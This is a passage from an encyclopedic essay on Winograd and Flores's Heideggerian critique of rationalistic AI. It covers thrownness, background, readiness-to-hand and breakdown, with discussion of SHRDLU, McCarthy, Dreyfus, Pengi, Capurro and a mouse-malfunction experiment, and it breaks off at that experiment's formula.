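# Winograd and Flores's Heideggerian argument: thrownness, breakdown and readiness-to-hand

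## The authors, their sources and the view of thought they attacked

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), the American computer scientist Terry Winograd and the Chilean engineer and former government minister Fernando Flores argued that most people who build computers wrongly picture thinking as forming an inner description of the world and reasoning from it. They opposed this picture with ideas drawn mainly from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), who held that people deal with most situations without describing them. Winograd and Flores were writing about design and wanted to make computer systems better. They also concluded that a program has only as much of the human background as its programmers have spelled out, and that nobody can spell out all of it.

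### How the two came to work together

Winograd was an artificial intelligence researcher who had spent his career building the kind of system that the book attacks. He took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), moved to Stanford University in 1973 and also worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. The preface describes his work as designing formal languages and programs for representing language and knowledge.

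Between 1970 and 1973, Flores directed state-owned corporations in Chile and served President Salvador Allende as Minister of Economics and Minister of Finance. He was interested in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in systems, and wrote to Stafford Beer, one of its leading figures, for help with the Chilean economy. Himanka describes what followed in *Ohjelmoinnin fenomenologisista lähtökohdista*. Beer came, and the two men began Cybersyn, a network for monitoring and steering production across the country. After the military coup of 1973 ended the project, Flores spent three years in prison, where he read smuggled books, including works by Heidegger and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. Riegler writes in *Konstruierte Illusionen* that Amnesty International's intervention secured his release in 1976. Flores then went to California and took a doctorate at Berkeley,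 where his supervisors included the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

Winograd and Flores began collaborating at least eight years before the book was published. Stanford's archive holds a 24-page draft, *How can we understand cognition?*, dated 19 March 1978, among the materials for a seminar in computational linguistics that Winograd taught that winter. The catalogue lists Flores as the draft's creator and Winograd as a contributor. According to the book's preface, a dialogue grew into a paper and then, through drafts whose focus shifted dramatically, into a book. The 1978 draft could plausibly be that paper. Winograd's name comes first on the book's cover, but Himanka reports that Winograd later said Flores had led the work.

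### SHRDLU

Winograd owed his reputation to SHRDLU, the program he wrote for his doctorate between 1968 and 1970. It displayed a simulated table of colored blocks and pyramids on a television screen, and users typed to it in English on a teletype. The program could carry out orders and answer questions about the table and its own moves. When a user asked why it had moved a block, it printed the step of its plan that the move served. If the user kept asking why, it eventually printed "because you asked me to".

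In one exchange, the user began a question about a steeple, and the program interrupted with a message that the word was not in its vocabulary. The user defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and asked whether there were any now. The program answered no. The user then told it to build one, and it did.

This was remarkable for 1970, but it also shows how small the program's world was. "Steeple" now meant only that stack, and the program had no way to represent a church. About fifty words were enough to describe every object and location on the table. Winograd (1973) had deliberately kept the subject matter small so that he could study how language works in a setting of physical objects, events and continuing conversation. In a 1991 interview, he acknowledged that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line, that a question close to one in the dialogue would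 probably have got an answer, and that he had never tried to make the program something other people could use.

Researchers of the time hoped to enlarge such toy worlds step by step until they reached everyday common sense. According to Riegler, this went wrong because as a world grows, the number of possible sequences of moves explodes, and so does the number of cases a programmer must foresee. Winograd ran into this problem himself when he tried and failed to develop a language for representing knowledge in which meanings could be built from syntactic parts.

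### The rationalistic tradition

Winograd and Flores did not think that the trouble lay in SHRDLU's size. They traced it to a much older view of what thinking is, which they named the rationalistic tradition and which chapter 2 of the book boils down to a method:

1. Describe the situation as a set of identifiable objects with definite properties.
2. Find general rules that hold for situations in terms of such objects and properties.
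3. Apply the rules logically to the case at hand and conclude what to do.

Himanka notes that Winograd and Flores considered the name "analytic tradition" but dropped it to stay out of existing quarrels between schools of philosophy. Their term "rationalistic" also covers empiricists, since someone who collects observations, generalizes from them and calculates what to do next is following the method as faithfully as Descartes did. The tradition owes its prestige to the natural sciences, where the method has worked extremely well, and people have come to take it as the model of all intelligent thought.

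Suppose a traveler at home has a flight at three o'clock. Step 1 lists the facts: the car is in the drive with a full tank, and the airport is forty minutes away by road and seventy by train. Step 2 supplies general rules, for instance that travelers must arrive an hour before departure and that a car with fuel can go anywhere the road goes. Step 3 applies arithmetic and logic. To reach the airport by two, the traveler must either leave by train at 12:50 or leave by car at 1:20 and pay for parking. If the traveler would rather leave later than avoid the parking fee, the conclusion is to take the car. Claire O'Malley, in *Book Reviews*, describes the general form of this last step, as Winograd and Flores present it, as listing all the alternatives, determining all the consequences of each, and comparing the sets of consequences.

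This reasoning is sound, and Winograd and Flores did not dispute it. They accepted that the method works where one can fix the objects and rules in advance. They were interested in how the list in step 1 comes about. The weather, the neighbor's dog and the color of the car are also facts about the day, but the traveler never has to consider and reject them. By the time there are two alternatives to compare, the question has already been narrowed to cars, trains and clocks. Winograd and Flores call this narrowing the hard part in their discussion of managers, who supposedly spend their days choosing among options.

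### Explicit representation and symbolic AI

Step 3 of the example operates on sentences about a car, not on the car itself. Each sentence is an explicit representation, a symbol or structure that stands for something in the world and that a person or program manipulates in its place. SHRDLU worked this way throughout. It represented a red cube as a name tied to recorded facts about the cube's shape, its color and what it stood on, and it planned by working on those records.

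Many philosophers and psychologists have believed that the mind works with stand-ins for things in the world. On this view, when I think of the neighbor's cat, my mind directly handles a stand-in for the cat. Winograd and Flores call this assumption the representation hypothesis. O'Malley defines it as the claim that thought consists in manipulating symbolic representations in the mind, which we can understand as referring to objects and properties in the world.

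Symbolic AI, built from hand-written symbols and rules, was the main kind of AI when the book appeared, and it closely matched the rationalistic picture. Computers of the period needed instructions for everything, so programmers first had to put into symbols any facts about the world that a program would use (step 1). They added rules for getting from one state of affairs to another (step 2), and the program searched for a sequence of rule applications that led from the present state to the desired one (step 3). In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, claimed that a physical system for manipulating symbols has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. If they were right, the three steps are what intelligence consists of, in people as well as machines, and not just a technique for hard problems.

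O'Malley thought that no one really held the view of language that Winograd and Flores attacked. She accused them of caricaturing AI work on meaning as a naive theory on which words simply correspond to things. But John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, defended something close to the view of thought they attacked. In *The rationalist approach to AI* (1986) he restated his 1958 proposal to store what a robot knows, including its goals and the effects of its actions, as sentences of mathematical logic. The robot's program would try to deduce a sentence of the form "should(action)" and perform the action when it succeeded. His example in 1958 was a two-step plan for getting to the airport. He allowed that a program could keep pictures in a more convenient form than sentences, and that some computations need not be deductions. The charge of caricature therefore has some force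 against the details of Winograd and Flores's description, but much less against its core.

McCarthy also recognized that one can never finish stating the conditions under which an action will work, because someone can always invent another obstacle. His example was rowing a boat across a river. He proposed to handle this with non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program assumes that nothing unusual stands in the way and withdraws its conclusion if it learns otherwise. The traveler's program would assume the road was open until it received news of a closure. McCarthy complained that critics of AI had ignored this work, which had been in print since 1980. He thought, though, that programs would also need a formal treatment of context, which he was not ready to publish. In a separate note, *Winograd's vagueness* (1986), he conceded that some examples in Winograd and Flores's book were difficult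 for the existing formalisms to handle.

Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides accepted that no list of conditions is ever complete. McCarthy saw this as a reason to build a better logic. Winograd and Flores took it as evidence that people do not start from lists, and they turned to Heidegger for an account of what people do start from.

### Heidegger, by way of Dreyfus

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger asks what it means for anything to be. That is a strange question to bring to computer design, and only a small part of his answer matters here. He had learned phenomenology, the careful description of experience as people live it, from Edmund Husserl. He began with ordinary human life because only human beings can raise the question.

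Philosophers had usually begun with a mind that has thoughts and perceptions, and a separate world of objects. They then had to explain how the mind can know that anything exists outside it. Kant called it a scandal that nobody had proved this. Heidegger replied, in a passage Winograd and Flores quote, that the scandal was that people expected such proofs and attempted them "again and again". In his view, anyone who asks for the proof has already split experience into a perceiving subject and an outside object, and people make that split only by stepping back from an involvement that was there first. Heidegger called this involvement being-in-the-world, meaning that human existence is already caught up with things and people before any division into a mind and outside objects. The "in" is closer to the sense of being in a trade or a family than to that of being in a box.

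Heidegger rejected inner pictures even in memory, where they seem hardest to do without. In lectures of 1925, which Himanka cites, he described calling to mind a bridge he knew and insisted that he recalled the bridge itself, not an image of it.

If this is right, the three-step method starts too late, because step 1 requires someone to stand apart from a situation and take inventory of it. For Heidegger, people sometimes do this, but from within a situation they are already handling. Winograd and Flores built on this with further terms from *Being and Time*, chiefly thrownness (always finding oneself in a situation one did not choose) and readiness-to-hand (the way a tool is present to someone absorbed in using it).

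Winograd and Flores read Heidegger largely through Hubert Dreyfus, who had attacked AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and extended the attack in *What Computers Can't Do*. AI researchers reacted badly, and Seymour Papert, who supervised Winograd's doctorate at MIT, answered with a memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. In a paper given at a Berkeley conference in September 1989 and published in French as *Heidegger et la conception des systèmes informatiques* (1993), Winograd said that computer scientists knew Heidegger almost exclusively through Dreyfus's interpretations, which had deeply influenced his own work. In an e-mail of August 2017, which Mihai Nadin quotes in *In folly ripe. In reason rotten* (2017), he wrote that Dreyfus had recast Heidegger in terms that people with a scientific or engineering background could follow, and that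 "this is what Flores and I picked up on".

Flores had been reading Heidegger in a Chilean prison before he studied under Dreyfus, so Dreyfus cannot have been his only source for Heidegger's ideas. Winograd remarked that Flores, who was not a computer scientist, came to Heidegger from a different direction and interpreted him more radically.

In both statements, Winograd is candid about how much of Heidegger was left out. He said in 1989 that the influence on computing came from the more practical notions in Division I of *Being and Time*, the part on everyday life, and that Heidegger's questions about technological society had not reached the people who develop the technology. This is a large omission, because Heidegger had a dark view of computers. He thought Western metaphysics had been heading all along toward the treatment of language as information and the thinking machines that it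 invites. Winograd and Flores, by contrast, wanted to build better machines. They said in their preface that they were not attempting a scholarly book, and their account of Heidegger is imprecise in places. For example, they gloss being-in-the-world as "Dasein", which is Heidegger's word for the human being who exists in that way.

Winograd and Flores also drew on Hans-Georg Gadamer, the German philosopher of interpretation, who argued that people can understand things only because they have prejudices, in the literal sense of judgments made beforehand. Maturana gave them a biological argument to the same end, that events in the environment trigger changes in a nervous system without leaving a map of the environment inside it. They took from the speech-act theory of J. L. Austin and Searle the view that to promise or request something is to act and to incur commitments. Flores wanted this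 view because he thought Heidegger had described people's dealings with equipment far more precisely than their dealings with one another.

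## Thrownness and background: acting without a full description of the situation

Thrownness, Heidegger's *Geworfenheit*, is the condition of always being in a situation one did not choose and having to act in it without first standing back from it. This is a problem for the rationalistic method, whose first step is to describe the situation, because a thrown person has to act before any description is ready. Winograd and Flores thought the idea looked obscure only because the experience is so ordinary, and they used the example of a meeting to explain it.

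### Chairing a contentious meeting

Winograd and Flores describe a meeting where about fifteen people must decide whether their organization should bring in a new computer system. Opinions differ sharply, and unless the chair takes a strong role, the loudest will repeat their fixed positions until everyone else gives up. Winograd and Flores make six observations about the chair's situation. A critic might object that these apply only to people in a hurry. We can test this by imagining that the same people argue by letter over two months, and that the chair decides whose letters to circulate and when to call a vote.

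Someone chairing a discussion cannot avoid acting, because staying quiet also has effects by letting the discussion continue as it is. The same is true when the discussion is held by letter, though it happens more slowly. A chair who does nothing for a week has let that week's argument take its own course.

The chair also can't pause the meeting to reflect. Anyone who stops to analyze Joe's remark misses the next one and allows it by default, which is why people leave such meetings thinking of what they should have said. This observation is purely about time, since a chair who was discussing the matter by letter could think about Joe's remark overnight.

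The chair also cannot predict the effects of an action. If the chair cuts a speaker off, the group may start arguing about heavy-handedness. If the chair passes over an opponent, he may shout his opinion anyway, or a friend may take it up for him. Winograd and Flores add that time to reflect would not help. This is a little overstated, because a chair who has known Joe for ten years can often guess what he will do. But their argument only requires that the chair cannot count on careful planning to find steps that work, and the same is true for letters.

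During the meeting the chair has no stable representation of what is going on. Afterwards it is easy to say that Smith's group tried to stop the computer by keeping the talk on costs, that Wilson's group wanted control of scheduling whatever happened, and that Evans, who could have gone either way, was the key. The rationalistic method starts from this kind of description, with factions as its objects and their goals as properties. At the time, the chair had only fragments, some of them contradictory. Two months to think would have helped only partly, because some of the pattern did not exist until late in the argument; Evans, for example, had not yet made up his mind.

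Even the description given after the meeting is an interpretation. Evans might say that Smith was competing with him for a promotion and brought up training to expose the difficulties in Evans's group. No one can settle conclusively which account is right, and the people involved may not know their own motives. Time pressure doesn't explain this uncertainty, because the meeting is over.

Finally, the chair changes the situation by speaking. A chair who says "Let's have somebody on the other side talk" has divided the room into sides. Others may object that they are not taking sides, but then they are discussing a division the chair introduced. The same sentence would have the same effect in a letter.

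Haste therefore explains one of the six observations entirely and another in part. The rest would trouble a chair with unlimited time.

### Heidegger's wider sense

Heidegger applied the term to a whole life, not only to its busy moments. Nobody chooses a native language, a century or a family, and these largely determine which lives are open to a person. On Heidegger's account, as Stahl describes it in *Interpretation as Explication in Language*, people always exist in a world that already has meaning and that opens up possible ways of understanding themselves. The chair could have turned the job down, but did not choose to live in a world of organizations, votes and promotions, where a person can be a fair chair or a pushover.

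Practical readers tend to take up only the smaller part of thrownness. Dias (2006), in *Heidegger's Resonance with Engineering*, takes it to emphasize the importance of context, which engineers constantly deal with. Winograd counted thrownness among Heidegger's more practical notions. The example of the meeting illustrates acting without surveying the situation, but it reveals little about the inheritance that makes a meeting possible. Winograd and Flores discuss that inheritance mainly as "background".

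### People also make plans

Winograd and Flores may seem to have picked an example that suits their argument, because a contentious meeting is among the least planned activities in office life. People also book flights months ahead, and the rationalistic method is a fair description of how most people fill in their tax returns. Even a meeting can be partly planned, and a sensible chair will have phoned Evans the day before.

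In *Pengi* (1987), the MIT researchers Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote that nobody could doubt that people often make and follow plans. But they argued that "before and beneath" any planning, a person is continually deciding what to do now. The chair who telephoned Evans, for example, must still judge whether to call on him when he wavers. In an essay reproduced on Chapman's website Meaningness, they suggested that abstract reasoning appears late in human development because it is parasitic on concrete activity, though they left open how it could arise from such activity.

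Dreyfus similarly held in *Reflexão crítica* (1991) that people need reflection where their ordinary ways of coping are insufficient, but that it cannot play the central role philosophers have given it. In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language* (1998), he added that decision-makers respond to a situation intuitively and then, when time permits, deliberate to check and adjust their intuitions.

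Winograd and Flores went further and denied that anyone can escape thrownness by stepping back. O'Malley quotes a line from the book: "we do not escape our thrownness, but shift our domain of concern". A chair who calls a recess to think must now manage the recess while fifteen people talk by the coffee machine.

These replies make it plausible that plans rest on something unplanned, but they don't settle how much of human thought is planning, which none of these writers measures. Chapman later wrote in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that plans are neither necessary nor necessarily useful in activity, which allows for the many cases where a plan helps. The example of the meeting is not enough to support the general claim. To extend it to tax returns, Winograd and Flores need the concept of background. Someone filling in a return has to know what counts as income, and has to understand the words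 in the notes that explain it.

### Background and the regress

The background consists of the shared practices and assumptions that make things intelligible. Nobody can spell it out in full. As Winograd and Flores write, "Our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit."

Winograd and Flores took from Gadamer the idea that relying on prior judgments is not a defect. Gadamer called these prejudices "simply conditions whereby we experience something". People have them because they have a history. A chair who has sat through many meetings hears one remark as a point of order and another as an insult. Without any prejudices, the chair would hear only noise, not a neutral version of the meeting. Prejudices can still be wrong. The chair may wrongly expect Joe to be obstructive and may discover the mistake, but only by relying on other expectations, such as how obstructive people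 behave.

Why could a patient person not write the whole background down? O'Malley complained that it was unclear whether Winograd and Flores were making a logical claim or a weaker, pragmatic one. The pragmatic claim would be that the list is too long for anyone to finish. The logical claim needs an argument, and the usual one is a regress. Suppose that the chair announces a rule:

1. Everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice. People must now know what counts as speaking, and whether a muttered "nonsense" uses up a turn.
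2. The chair adds that remarks under ten seconds do not count. Joe then delivers four insults of nine seconds each.
3. The chair explains that the exception was only for remarks that clarify something. People must now know what clarifying is.

People can understand each statement of the background only against further background, so no list can contain everything a person needs to understand that list. This regress counts against the idea that understanding consists entirely of statements. The argument is compatible with putting any particular assumption into words, and the chair has just done so with several. In practice, people stop asking for rules quite early because they see what the rule is for.

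This makes "implicit beliefs and assumptions" an unfortunate phrase. Dreyfus (1991), in *A linguagem de Heidegger para descrever o "ser" humano*, quotes a writer who objects that words like "assumptions" must be literally wrong for the background, since they imply that it consists of representations. If it did, one could reasonably ask people to state it. For Dreyfus, the background is at bottom a skill, such as knowing how to take turns at a meeting, and the regress ends with that skill.

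### Water in the refrigerator

Chapter 5 of the book has a short exchange that can be used to test this idea. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person looks, sees none and asks where it is, and the second answers that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

The reply is chemically correct, but it is useless and probably rude to someone who wants a drink. Distinguishing a chemical sense of "water" from a drinking sense, and saying that the question used the drinking sense, does not always solve the problem, and Chapman gives counterexamples in Meaningness' *purpose of meaning*. In a biochemistry laboratory, the eggplant is a helpful warning if the person asking wants to store a substance that traces of water would ruin. If two people lost in a desert find an eggplant bush growing in an abandoned refrigerator, they want water to drink,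 and the eggplant is a good answer. Someone at home might also say yes and mean the lemonade, which is not water in either sense but may do just as well.

A more careful definition, such as "liquid that the person asking would be willing to drink", brings the regress back. It has to include the water in the eggplant when people are desperate enough and exclude it in an ordinary kitchen, and somebody would then have to define "desperate enough".

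The exchange is good evidence that the right answer depends on why someone is asking. It is weaker evidence that nobody could represent those reasons, since a program with a record that the questioner was thirsty and at home might answer correctly. McCarthy, who had conceded that some of the book's examples were hard for existing formalisms, said he especially liked this one. Chapman concedes that the story is misleading in one respect, because it presents talk without the setting that real speakers always have. In a real kitchen, hardly anyone would notice the question's second meaning.

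### Whether language must refer to the world

If no definition fixes what "water" means, we need another explanation of how people manage to talk about it. Winograd and Flores followed Maturana, who held that speakers use language to orient one another within a domain they have built up together, not to denote things in an independent world. On this account, people can converse without an objective criterion of meaning. They need enough coupling, that is, habits adjusted to one another through a shared history, to make misunderstandings rare. They also need a standing commitment to talk things over when a misunderstanding, or breakdown, occurs.

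O'Malley replied that few would deny the need for shared understanding, but that "at some point and in some way language has to refer to the world". She added that this need not imply the naive theory of meaning that, in her view, Winograd and Flores had wrongly attributed to AI.

The refrigerator example supports O'Malley's objection. If both speakers mean a bottle of drinking water and believe one is there, their habits match perfectly, but they can still find the shelf empty. Winograd and Flores could call this a breakdown that sends the pair back to their conversation, but the speakers learn they were wrong from the empty shelf, not from any mismatch between them. The objection therefore damages the theory of meaning taken from Maturana, but it does much less harm to the claim about background, because the speakers still needed shared habits to be talking about a bottle rather than an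 eggplant.

### Writing the background down as facts

Someone could also accept that people rely on a background and try to write it down as a very large collection of facts. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy's 1986 postscript to his 1971 Turing Award lecture, explains that this is attractive because one fact can serve many purposes. A program that knows that colliding objects make a noise could use this fact to make a noise or to avoid making one. It could also conclude, from a squeal of brakes with no crash after it, that two cars had missed each other. McCarthy wanted a general database of such facts that any program could consult.

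McCarthy admitted that the database "still seems elusive", even with non-monotonic reasoning. A critic of an axiom for "The book is on the table" can ask what may lie between the book and the table, or how much gravity a spacecraft needs before the word "on" applies. McCarthy concluded that there is no most general context, a view surprisingly close to Winograd and Flores's, and he proposed putting contexts into the logic.

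In *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), McCarthy wrote ist(c, p) for "the proposition p is true in the context c". For example, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and "Holmes is a Supreme Court justice" is true in the context of American legal history. Each such formula holds within an outer context, which itself sits within another, so this approach also leads to a regress, which McCarthy called infinite but harmless. A program can treat its current outer context as given and move beyond it to relax an assumption. It does not need a complete description of a context to reason about it, and McCarthy granted that nobody can list all the assumptions that people in a conversation share.

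This is a good logical answer to the regress because a program can reason from an incomplete description, but it does not explain how the program would recognize which context it is in. McCarthy called the question of when and how a system should move beyond its outer context "entirely an open subject".

Dreyfus put that question at the center of his objection. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued that readers of "The box was in the pen" think of a playpen because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Dreyfus replied that if someone whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, "pen" may well mean a writing pen. The facts about size are the same in both cases, but their significance depends on the context.

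Around 1970, researchers tried to remove such ambiguity with micro-worlds, isolated contexts in which each word had only one meaning. SHRDLU was the most successful. Roger Schank then wrote scripts for stereotyped situations, such as eating in a restaurant, and Marvin Minsky proposed similar structures called frames, using the example of a birthday party. The right script removes most of the ambiguity, but the program must first choose it, and a birthday party in a restaurant fits two. Dreyfus argued that this choice would require a master frame containing every context of everyday life, which would amount to the background itself.

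Dreyfus holds that nobody can even begin to state this background as a set of beliefs, because it is a set of social skills, each of which makes sense only in light of the rest. He cites Husserl, who tried for 25 years to spell out people's ordinary understanding of the world and at 75 called himself a perpetual beginner. Husserl's experience is evidence that the task is hard, but the claim that it is impossible depends on a difference in kind between skills and beliefs, which Dreyfus asserts here more than he proves. His argument is also about lists of facts that people enter by hand. It does not cover computers that learn from text, which have since come to converse fluently in ordinary language.

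### A program that improvised

Agre and Chapman tried to build improvisation into Pengi, a program that played the video game Pengo. Spector's *Situated Activity* quotes their description of the game. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and a bee that gets close enough kills it. The penguin and the bees can both kick blocks to send them sliding. If a program stopped to work out a long sequence of moves, the bees might move before it finished. Pengi had no explicit model of the world and made no plans. It kept deciding what to do next, yet its play looked planned.

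Pengi picked things out by their relation to the penguin and to what the penguin was doing, which Agre called deictic representation. It would register something like "the bee that is chasing me", whichever bee that was, whereas a conventional program might store a name and position for every bee. Agre cited Heidegger as an influence on the idea. It also had an engineering advantage, because simple, fast circuits could implement it without matching patterns or assigning values to variables. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon later argued that Pengi did use symbols.

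Winograd thought Agre's work was a real departure from the planning tradition but saw a wide gap between the theory and the program, Pengi. Agre had studied everyday routines, such as the walk from his apartment to the subway, and had written about how much detail people overlook in them. Pengi, by contrast, acted on representations of game boards inside the computer rather than on a real game machine, and everything in its world came from a fully defined list of clearly bounded objects. Agre acknowledged that this only distantly resembled activity in the physical world. Winograd thought it was clear that Agre had accepted such a domain because he needed it to get a working model at all.

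Agre and Chapman's game-playing program Pengi had to act at once, without first surveying its situation, much like the person chairing the meeting in Winograd and Flores's example. But Agre and Chapman had decided before the game began what kinds of things it would contain, so a block could never turn out to be something else. Nobody at the meeting has a complete list of what it contains, and a remark about training can turn out to be about a promotion.

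## Ready-to-hand, present-at-hand and breakdown: how tools come to be noticed

People using a familiar tool often pay it no attention, and Heidegger thought this was the normal way to deal with tools. Winograd and Flores concluded from his account that people can use a tool without describing it to themselves. They also concluded that a tool becomes an object with properties only when something goes wrong, a claim that is much harder to defend.

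### The hammer

A carpenter driving a nail thinks about the joint and hardly at all about the hammer. Heidegger calls a tool ready-to-hand when someone is absorbed in using it like this. If the carpenter weighs the hammer and reads off 600 grams, it is present-at-hand, an object with properties that the carpenter considers apart from its use. Between these two conditions, Heidegger described a third, the unready-to-hand. When the head works loose or the hammer has gone missing, the carpenter still thinks of it as a hammer, but as one that is failing to do its job.

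In *Being and Time*, Heidegger held that nobody can discover readiness-to-hand just by looking at a thing's outward appearance, however closely. One has to use the thing, as a carpenter uses a hammer. Use has "its own kind of sight", which he called circumspection, and this guides the hand. He also thought that people understand a whole set of equipment before any single item. They first encounter a room as somewhere to live rather than as a space between four walls, and a hammer makes sense to them only along with nails, boards and something to build.

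Only someone who has learned to use the hammer can use it without noticing it. A beginner has to think about where to grip the handle and how to keep the face square to the nail.

Winograd and Flores turned the hammer example into a claim about cognition. The blog post *we design ourselves in language selective attention rules* (2007) summarizes their point that someone driving a nail need not use any explicit representation of the hammer, because the ability comes from "familiarity with hammering" rather than knowledge of a hammer. Winograd and Flores thought a carpenter could do without what the rationalistic picture requires, namely facts about the hammer's weight and balance and a rule for swinging things of that kind.

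### When a letter fails to appear

Winograd and Flores's own example is a person writing on a word processor. While the work goes well, the writer thinks about what to say and watches the words appear. Hands, a keyboard, circuits and several layers of software all help put the words on the screen, but the writer notices none of them until a letter fails to appear.

1. The writer looks down, and the keyboard stands out as a thing with a property, such as a stuck key.
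2. If the keys all move freely, the writer may learn that the program has separate components, one that handles the keyboard and one that manages the screen, and that the bug is in the first.
3. If the trouble is serious, the writer may have to work through a whole network of details about the hardware and software.

None of these objects was part of the writer's activity a minute earlier. The engineers who built the system knew about them, but Winograd and Flores point out that the engineers also relied on equipment they took for granted and would have noticed only if it failed.

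Winograd and Flores call such an interruption a breakdown. In a passage that the Polish website Techsty reproduces, they define it as a moment when people's "habitual, standard, comfortable" being-in-the-world, their ordinary involvement with things, is interrupted. A pen that skips is enough; nothing has to be physically broken. They considered breakdowns useful for revealing to people their own practices and equipment, perhaps for the first time.

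### Noticing properties and creating them

The claim that breakdown reveals equipment is modest. People overlook a tool while it works and notice it when it stops working. Most readers can confirm this from experience with a car or a zipper.

On page 36 of the book, however, Winograd and Flores endorse a much stronger view, which they credit to Heidegger. On this view, the world does not come already divided into objects with properties. Objects and properties "arise only in an event of breaking down", when people meet things as present-at-hand. The keyboard example counts against this. The letter failed to appear because the key was stuck, so the key must have had that property before the breakdown made the writer notice it.

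Winograd and Flores might reply that they meant the objects did not exist for the writer, which is true but is only the modest claim again. They could also say that people's purposes decide how they divide a machine into parts. *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017) quotes a passage in which they come close to this view. They deny that computers exist outside language as things with objective features, and add that people create them in conversation as they "cope with and anticipate breakdown". This view is reasonable for a "keyboard handler", since another team of engineers might have divided the program differently, but much less so for a jammed key, which would have stopped the letter however anyone described it.

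Winograd and Flores give a more careful version later in the book, on page 97, quoted in Rutgers University's *Creativity And Commitment*. They write that people's ability to treat experience as involving present-at-hand objects is "derived from a pre-conscious experience of them as ready-to-hand". In this version, the ready-to-hand way of dealing with things comes first, but the things themselves can still have existed all along.

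Their argument about thinking does not need the strong claim. If carpenters hammer without consulting a description, it doesn't matter whether the hammer had a weight beforehand. But the modest claim is too weak to support the argument, because a typist's brain may keep track of where the keys are even if the typist never notices the keyboard.

### Capurro's objections

The philosopher Rafael Capurro (1992), in *Informatics and Hermeneutics*, called the sentence on page 36 an oversimplification. Heidegger had distinguished three kinds of disturbance. A tool may be unusable, because it is damaged or the material does not suit it. It may be missing, and people notice its absence more the more urgently they need it. Or a working tool may be in the way, so that someone must deal with it before continuing. For a writer, these could be a stuck key, a charger left at the office, and a software update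 window that covers half the page.

Capurro argues that the thing remains a tool in all three cases. The writer sees the update window as something to close, not as a gray rectangle of a certain width. Heidegger wrote that damaged equipment is "still not just a Thing which occurs somewhere" and that it "has constantly been present-at-hand too". Neither remark fits the idea that breakdown turns ready-to-hand things into present-at-hand ones. Winograd and Flores knew about the intermediate condition, since they mention unreadiness-to-hand and give a missing hammer as one example, but they moved too quickly from there to objects with properties.

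This objection refutes the strong claim as a reading of Heidegger, but it mostly doesn't affect the argument about cognition. A carpenter who notices a loose hammer head may still have been hammering without a description until then. But Winograd and Flores lose a convenient explanation of where descriptions come from, because someone who notices that a tool is failing has not yet made the neutral inventory that the rationalistic method requires.

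Stahl adds that, for Heidegger, a person's understanding of the situation breaks down, not the activity itself. The person then reinterprets the tool, and the new understanding can become tacit again. This helps explain why a typist who has learned to hit the sticky E key harder suffers no breakdown, even though the keyboard is defective.

Capurro then argues that the scientific attitude does not come from breakdown. Heidegger described someone who stops regarding a hammer as a tool and instead regards it "as a corporeal thing subject to the law of gravity". According to Capurro, Heidegger attributed this to a change-over in the person's understanding, which can happen while the hammer is in perfect order. Someone who weighs a good hammer to work out the postage makes the same change, though nothing has gone wrong. Science can even study things as ready-to-hand, as economics does.

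This somewhat weakens the argument about cognition. Winograd and Flores treated explicit representation as derived from breakdowns in people's activity. But if people can describe things whenever they like, they may do so often, even while their work is going well. To keep the argument, Winograd and Flores would have to drop the word "only" and claim that much skilled activity goes on without such descriptions, whatever prompts people to make them.

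Capurro also complains that Winograd and Flores focused on the wrong thing. Heidegger discussed broken tools to show how people become aware of the world, meaning the web of purposes and meanings they live in. When a typed letter fails to appear on the screen, the writer may think first of the application due at five o'clock and the job that depends on it. The keyboard example mentions the screen manager and keyboard handler but leaves out these purposes. The omission makes the example less faithful to Heidegger, but restoring the purposes would also help the case about cognition by tying the example to the background.

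Capurro also finds a contradiction between Heidegger and Maturana. Maturana's living systems are closed, in that they produce their own components and so define their own boundaries. Heidegger held that human beings are always already "outside", among the things they deal with. Capurro calls the two views diametrically opposed. The argument about skilled tool use doesn't depend on Maturana, so it survives this contradiction, but the contradiction may help to explain the strong claim. According to the University of Warwick's *Winograd and Flores Chapter 6*, a set of notes on the book, Maturana saw objects and properties as relevant only within distinctions that an observer makes. The sentence on page 36 resembles that view at least as much as Heidegger's.

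Capurro's last objection concerns technology. In his later work, Heidegger saw modern technology as a way of revealing the world, rather than a collection of tools. Everything, including nature, appears in it as stock to order and control. He named it *Ge-stell*, usually translated as "enframing". Capurro thinks that Winograd and Flores missed this when they treated computers as tools for conversation, and that no better style of software design could change it. Winograd and Flores do touch on the wider issue in their preface, where they write that "in designing tools we are designing ways of being". Capurro's objection threatens their hopes for design, but it has no bearing on how a carpenter's mind works.

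### Disturbing a computer mouse

Heidegger's account of tools rests on descriptions of experience, which readers can only compare with their own, and not everyone reports the same thing. Dotov, Nie and Chemero searched a database of psychological research in December 2009 and found no laboratory work on Heidegger. In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (2010), they granted that his philosophy is not a psychological theory and cannot be tested directly, so they ran laboratory tests of two predictions that they thought followed from it.

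Their participants were students who played a 60-second video game. Each player moved a green dot with a mouse, and a blue dot fled from it in a partly random way. The player had to herd the blue dot to keep it near a gray circle in the middle of the screen. The researchers modeled the game on balancing a pole on a fingertip, where a person can keep control but never hold everything still. The students counted backwards by three out loud while they played.

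About halfway through, the mouse malfunctioned. The green dot began to jump around its correct position, though it still roughly followed the mouse. Dotov and his colleagues had adjusted the jumps in pilot trials to make the game difficult but not impossible. They wanted a tool that was failing but still in use, and so unready-to-hand.

In the first experiment, six students each played six trials, and the malfunction lasted three seconds. A motion tracker followed a marker on the hand, and the researchers analyzed the sideways acceleration in five-second blocks. They converted each block into a running total, cut the total into windows of *n* samples, fitted a straight line in each window and measured the typical distance *F(n)* between the data and the lines. This distance grows with the length of the window:

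*F(n)* ∝ *n*^α

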